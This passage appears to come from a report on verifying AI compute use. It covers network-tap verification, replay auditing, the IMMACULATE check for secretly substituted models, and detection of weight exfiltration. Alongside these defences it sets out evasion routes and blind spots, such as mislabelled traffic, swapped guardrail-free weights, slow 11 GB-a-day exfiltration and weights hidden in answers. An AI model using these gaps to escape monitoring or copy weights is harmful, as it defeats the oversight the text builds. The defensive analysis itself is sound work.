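Later proposals extended the idea to other kinds of work. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), secure hardware issues a receipt for each job, and the owner shows that the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how to count the operations behind a result when many chips contributed to it. Each chip adds its own operations to those of the chips whose output it used. Someone could reset the count by saving an earlier result and presenting it to the chips as new outside data. To prevent this, the hardware could require an audited explanation of outside data, or delay the data long enough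 to make the trick impractical.

### The MIRI proposal for low-trust verification

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system that works with existing chips and records what passes over the network. Cankaya assumes that the data centre's owner and the verifier are rival states, each willing to cheat if it can avoid being caught.

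| Part | How it works | State of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Simple devices hash all traffic into and out of a group of AI servers, and send the verifier only the hashes | Stock exchanges and security agencies use ordinary taps, but the version for two distrustful parties still needs engineering tests |
| Manifest | The owner keeps the traffic and a list of what each part of it was | A design only |
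| Auditing environment | The verifier picks hashes, and the owner must supply the matching traffic to at least three isolated computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party | Arms control and aviation offer precedents for parts of the design |
| Replay | The clusters repeat the claimed computation and release a result only if they agree | Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay on a 4-billion-parameter model, with slow software |
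| Memory tests (optional) | The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it under a deadline | Early experiments |
| Side-channel defences | Shielding, filters and jamming block signals that might bypass the taps | A survey of possible methods, with suitable equipment still to be developed |
| Resource accounting | The verifier compares the machines' capacity with the work they produced | Left for a later draft, because the work it would draw on is unpublished |

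The replay needs a record of the chip type, exact weights, software versions, how the work was divided among chips and the number of requests processed together at each step. Without these details, small rounding differences could make a genuine answer look false. The memory tests rely on speed, because a machine that used the space for a hidden model would have to fetch the random data from another machine. That takes one to two microseconds on a fast network, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from its own memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

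For a staff log, the taps would be the most useful part. The engineer's questions and the model's answers have to travel between him and the chips, so a tap would hash them even if they bypassed the gateway. The developer would then have to either list them in the manifest, where a program could compare them with the query log, or label them falsely.

Random checks would rarely catch a false label on so little traffic. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day. If about 11,000 random checks find no problem, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, but that could still be 4.8 million requests.

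The design depends on physical security, since data sent over an unmonitored cable would bypass the taps. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the people who enter and the equipment they touch, the cabling of the taps, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would also check random samples of optical parts, seals and other devices. Neither side would trust a chip the other had made, even after inspecting it. A developer and an auditor who trusted each other more could use simpler equipment, but they would still need to know that the taps covered every connection.

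The side-channel defences are meant to keep hidden communication below a few kilobits a second, because stopping it completely would be much harder. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out one terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years, but smuggling out the forty queries and their answers, at 10 KB per pair, would take 53 minutes.

Nobody has yet tested the complete system. Cankaya published the draft to attract criticism and says the design needs to withstand theoretical attacks before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

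### Checking that the stated model gave the answer

If an administrator loads weights without guardrails under an ordinary model's name, the log can contain an entry for every query and still name the wrong model. The number of queries and the chip-hours would both be correct. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for a similar problem, in which a company charges customers for one model and secretly uses a cheaper one.

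1. The company publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of the model.
2. For each token of an answer, the server records the scores from which it chose that token. It returns a commitment to these scores with the answer.
3. An auditor sends random queries that look like those of an ordinary customer. After receiving an answer, she reveals who she is and demands a proof.
4. The company runs the committed model along the same sequence of tokens and proves how far its scores differ from the recorded ones.

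Small differences are normal because of rounding. In tests with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the distance between the two sets of scores exceeded 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 0.017% of choices when the server ran the model as claimed. The share rose to 1.7% when the server used less precise numbers and to 11% when it ran the 8-billion-parameter version instead.

The auditor checks many answers, so the method does not need to catch every false one. With thresholds that should wrongly flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, it caught 42% to 99% of answers from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers computed at lower numerical precision. The false-alarm rate is a statistical estimate because the tests were too small to measure it directly.

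Recording and committing to the scores reduced the number of tokens the server could process by 0.3% to 1.0%. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the query, but Guo and colleagues propose only about 3,000 audits a day. Their prototype produced the proofs inside a TEE on an ordinary processor, so it still relied on a chip maker.

By one calculation, 3,000 audits would have at least a 30% chance of exposing a cheating company on any one day and would almost certainly expose it within a month. This assumes that the company wants to save money, cheats on at least 10% of queries and cannot recognise the auditor.

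An insider who switches the weights only for his own forty queries would escape detection if the auditor relied on her own queries, because those would all go to the correct model. To catch him, she would have to demand proofs for entries already in the log. A random sample of 3,000 entries would almost certainly miss all forty, so she would do better to choose entries in which a supposedly guarded model answered a question it normally refuses.

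Such checks would have to happen quickly, because the recorded scores take up about 1 KB per token, or roughly 460 TB a day for the assumed log, and the developer could not keep them for long. A guardrail-free model may also be only a slightly retrained version of the ordinary one, and the two models' scores could then be much closer than those of the models that Guo and colleagues compared. If the guardrail was a separate filter, switching it off would not change the scores at all.

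### Weights copied to outside machines

Compute accounting covers only the machines that the auditor knows about. Shavit points out that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards, because answering queries requires much less communication between chips than training does. The largest models might need several rented servers. If the engineer ran a copy on such hardware, he could ask it anything, and nothing unusual would appear in the developer's query log, chip-hours or network traffic.

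The best chance to detect the theft of model weights is while they are being sent out of the company's network. Sending one terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and a transfer of that size should stand out. A thief could instead send the same amount at 11 GB a day over three months, which would be much harder to notice among a large company's ordinary traffic.

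The storage system can also record how much data each account reads from the weight files, and a program can compare the total with what the logged jobs needed. If 50 jobs each loaded a one-terabyte model once, but the system supplied 51 terabytes, someone may have made an extra copy. A job that crashed and reloaded the model could produce the same total, so a reviewer would have to check the job's error records. This comparison would not detect weights copied from a server that had already loaded them for a legitimate job, because the storage figures would still match.

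A thief might also hide small pieces of the weights in a model's answers. The replay in Cankaya's design limits this because the auditing environment repeats the computation and checks that the model would have produced that text. Replay does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so the developer also needs to control who can attach devices to its servers.

Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for known ones. Supply-chain records, intelligence work and whistleblowers might reveal a secret site with thousands of chips, but are unlikely to reveal a few rented servers, whose owner may know who is paying but not which model is running.
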